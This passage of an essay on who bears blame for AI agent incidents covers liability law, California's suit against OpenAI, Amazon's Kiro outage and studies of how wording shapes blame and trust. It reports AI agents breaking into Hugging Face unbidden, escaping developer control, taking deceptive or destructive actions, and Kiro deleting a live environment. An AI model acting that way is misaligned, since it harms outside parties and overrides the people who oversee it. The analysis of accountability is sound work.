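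Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the person shows that it is likely. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

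Defenders of the tool view can reasonably cite the directive as a success. It treats an AI system as a product and gives injured people a stronger claim than AB 316 does.

Only individuals can claim under it, though, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, a company, or Moffatt, who lost only money. A maker can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For AI agents, that defence may depend on how good the available tests were.

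### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* criticizes public accounts for evoking "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". It instead calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and argues that it was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

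The state's lawyers describe hundreds of agents coordinating with one another, and models that "do not behave predictably" and often take deceptive or destructive actions to complete a task. They also call the attack foreseeable. These claims are consistent, because a company can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. Nobody at OpenAI could have known that agents would pick Hugging Face, but staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. The state's case is stronger because the agents were capable and hard to predict, which are both reasons OpenAI should have taken more care.

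California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court order, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Attorney General Rob Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

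OpenAI did not try to shift the blame in its reply. It said that it had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found. Whether this is a good defence is for the court to decide, but it concerns how OpenAI compares with its competitors, not who acted.

### When a company blames the user

Calling AI a tool can also shift blame. In December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". Kiro normally needs approval before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. Amazon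 added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or without AI.

Amazon was right that permissions mattered, but "user error" leaves out that, by the newspaper's account, Kiro chose deletion as its method. The label also draws attention to one employee's settings and away from the people who designed Kiro and those who decided that staff could use it on live systems. Amazon later required a second person to review access to such systems, which suggests that the fault was not only one engineer's.

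In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish names people in the engineer's position after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A person with little real control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

Experiments suggest that the public readily accepts this. In *The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (2024), Arnestad and colleagues found that people blamed a human more for an AI system's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control, even when there was no time to react, as in a crash involving a self-driving car. An approval button on a personal agent could have the same effect. If someone taps "approve" for the fortieth time that day and the agent empties their account, the company can cite that approval to blame them.

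### Principals, employees and animals

The legal scholar Noam Kolt thinks we can call AI an actor and still hold people accountable for it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that AI agents are "not mere tools, but *actors*". Economists and lawyers have long studied what happens when one party acts for another. In their terms, the principal is the party who delegates, such as a homeowner who has an estate agent sell a house.

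Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Four familiar problems arise:

- The agent may know things that the user does not, such as why a product is selling so well.
- The user has not said how far the agent's authority goes, for example whether it may use any website or make misleading claims.
- The agent may not be loyal to the user's interests.
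- The agent may pass parts of the job to other agents, which the user has never heard of.

Principals usually deal with these problems by paying for good results, watching the work, and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that this will be enough for AI agents. A bonus may not change how software does its task, a person cannot follow thousands of quick actions, and it is unclear how anyone would fine a program. He therefore treats an agent's independence as a reason to ask more of its principals. He proposes that the law divide liability among the people who design, operate and use agents, and that it make agents' activity easier to see.

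This borrows ideas from agency law without claiming that the law already applies. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent and that programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for change. He also reports an objection from another legal scholar, Simon Chesterman, that agency law could let the principal escape responsibility in the cases that matter most, when an AI system does something nobody wanted. This is because a principal is not normally bound by what an agent does outside its authority.

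Chesterman's objection is serious, but other parts of the law reach further. An employer must usually compensate people whom an employee injures in the course of the job, even if the employer had forbidden what the employee did. If a delivery driver speeds against company policy and hits a cyclist, the company pays. It may escape if the driver had abandoned the route to visit a friend. Keepers of dangerous animals have even less room for excuses. Rules vary from place to place, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

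| What caused the harm | Who has to pay | What the injured person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A hammer | The user, or the maker if the hammer was defective | That the user was careless or meant to do harm, or that there was a defect |
| An employee | The employer, and often the employee too | That the employee did wrong in the course of the job |
| A dog | The owner | In many places, that the owner knew the dog was dangerous |
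| A tiger | The keeper | That the tiger did the kind of harm that makes tigers dangerous |

A tiger is not a tool, but its choice of whom to bite does not make its keeper any less responsible. The animal rules also suit AI better than the employment rule in one respect. An injured person can sue an employee, and an employer can dismiss one, so the employee may bear part of the blame. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so if a court assigned it part of the blame, the victim could not collect that share.

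The law also treats dogs and tigers differently. For many dogs, the owner becomes liable only after learning of the dog's bad habits, much as a developer learns of a model's propensities from tests. The law treats every tiger as dangerous from the start because of what tigers in general can do, even if that tiger has never hurt anyone. If lawmakers held developers strictly liable for very capable hacking agents, they would be treating those agents like tigers. The same rule would be harsh on the developer of a coding agent that only tidies up spreadsheets.

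The comparison helps less when several people share control. A tiger usually has one keeper, but the payroll agent has a developer, an employer who runs it and an accountant who gives it tasks. The review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a proposal from Anat Lior to identify the principal by asking who was involved, who had the power to supervise, and who could directly control the agent's actions. The employer could have supervised the payroll agent and restricted its login, but only the developer could have changed how the model behaves when it gets stuck. A court might well hold both responsible.

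Some laws also require proof of intention, and an AI system may not have intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn that people could avoid such laws by having AI act for them. They recommend objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, that don't require proof of what the software intended. Although they call AI programs risky agents, they say the people who design, deploy and use them are the responsible parties.

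### What wording does to blame

Judges can examine the facts behind a label like "agent", but most people learn about AI incidents from headlines. Much of the research on how such labels affect blame began with an experiment about art. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500, and much of the publicity presented the AI as the artist. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues first found that people differed in how human-like they considered the AI, and that these differences correlated with their views on who deserved credit and responsibility. They then described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent.

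Human-like language led participants to give less responsibility to the artist, who had used the AI, and more to the technologist who had developed it. This is not quite what critics of the word "agent" would expect, since the maker did not escape blame. It makes sense if people think of whoever built an agent as something like its parent or trainer. The study predates ChatGPT and concerned a painting, so it is only a rough guide to how people would judge an agent that broke into a hospital's computers.

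Three later studies give the critics more support on one point. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system were more inclined to blame the system. But more blame for the AI need not mean less for its maker, just as someone can blame a reckless driver and also blame the company that hired him.

An AI system's *lack* of a mind can also protect a company. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) reports eight studies in which participants judged cases of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The studies compared an algorithm with a person rather than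 two descriptions of the same algorithm, so they did not test the effect of the word "tool". Still, they show that a company can benefit when people see its software as a neutral mechanism, which is close to how Workday described its product.

### What wording does to trust

The other worry is that human-like descriptions make people trust AI too much. In the largest relevant study, *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI, collecting about 12,000 over 12 months. They grouped the answers into 20 dominant metaphors and used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI seem.

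Over the year, the score for human-likeness rose by 34% and the score for warmth by 41%. These perceptions and the choice of metaphor accounted for about 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and about 18% in how willing they were to use it. That is a substantial link for a single short answer, though most of the variation remains unexplained. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to describe AI in human-like terms.

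Cheng and colleagues measured how people already thought, so their results cannot show that changing the words would change how much people trust AI. Someone may call AI a friend because they trust it, rather than the reverse. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of words in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in human-like language and some in plainer terms. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the products with the human-like descriptions. Trust depended more on the kind of product in combination with the kind of human-like language.

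These studies offer weak support for banning the word "agent" and better support for the view that the effects of human-like language depend on what it suggests. Language that suggests friendliness or good judgement gives readers a reason to trust a system. But a writer can warn readers that a system is able to delete a folder without asking, and do so without implying that it is friendly.

### Describing an agent fairly

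A description of an AI incident can mislead by leaving out what the machine did or what people did. "An AI agent went rogue" leaves out the company, and "an employee misconfigured a tool" leaves out the agent's choice, which made the misconfiguration matter. A fair description of the attack on Hugging Face would include both. A journalist could write that OpenAI ran hacking agents without using the monitoring software it had, and that the agents broke into a company nobody had told them to attack.

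The same approach works for Kiro. Amazon gave a coding agent enough access to delete a live system, and the agent deleted it. This description leaves readers to decide how much to blame the engineer, the managers and the designers.

Verbs also need some care, because "wanted", "panicked" and "felt sorry" suggest an inner life that no record of the agent's actions can establish, and they invite readers to forgive or resent the software. "Chose", "deleted" and "searched" are safer because they describe what such a record can show. If a writer needs to mention a reason the agent gave, such as a note that its task was impossible, the writer can report it as text that the model produced.

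Companies have the most influence over these impressions because they name and advertise the products. If a firm sells an agent as a tireless colleague and then, after an accident, calls it a tool that the customer misused, it is trying to benefit from both descriptions. Courts can hold the firm to the first description. If customers bought the agent because it would work without supervision, the firm should have expected them to leave it unsupervised.
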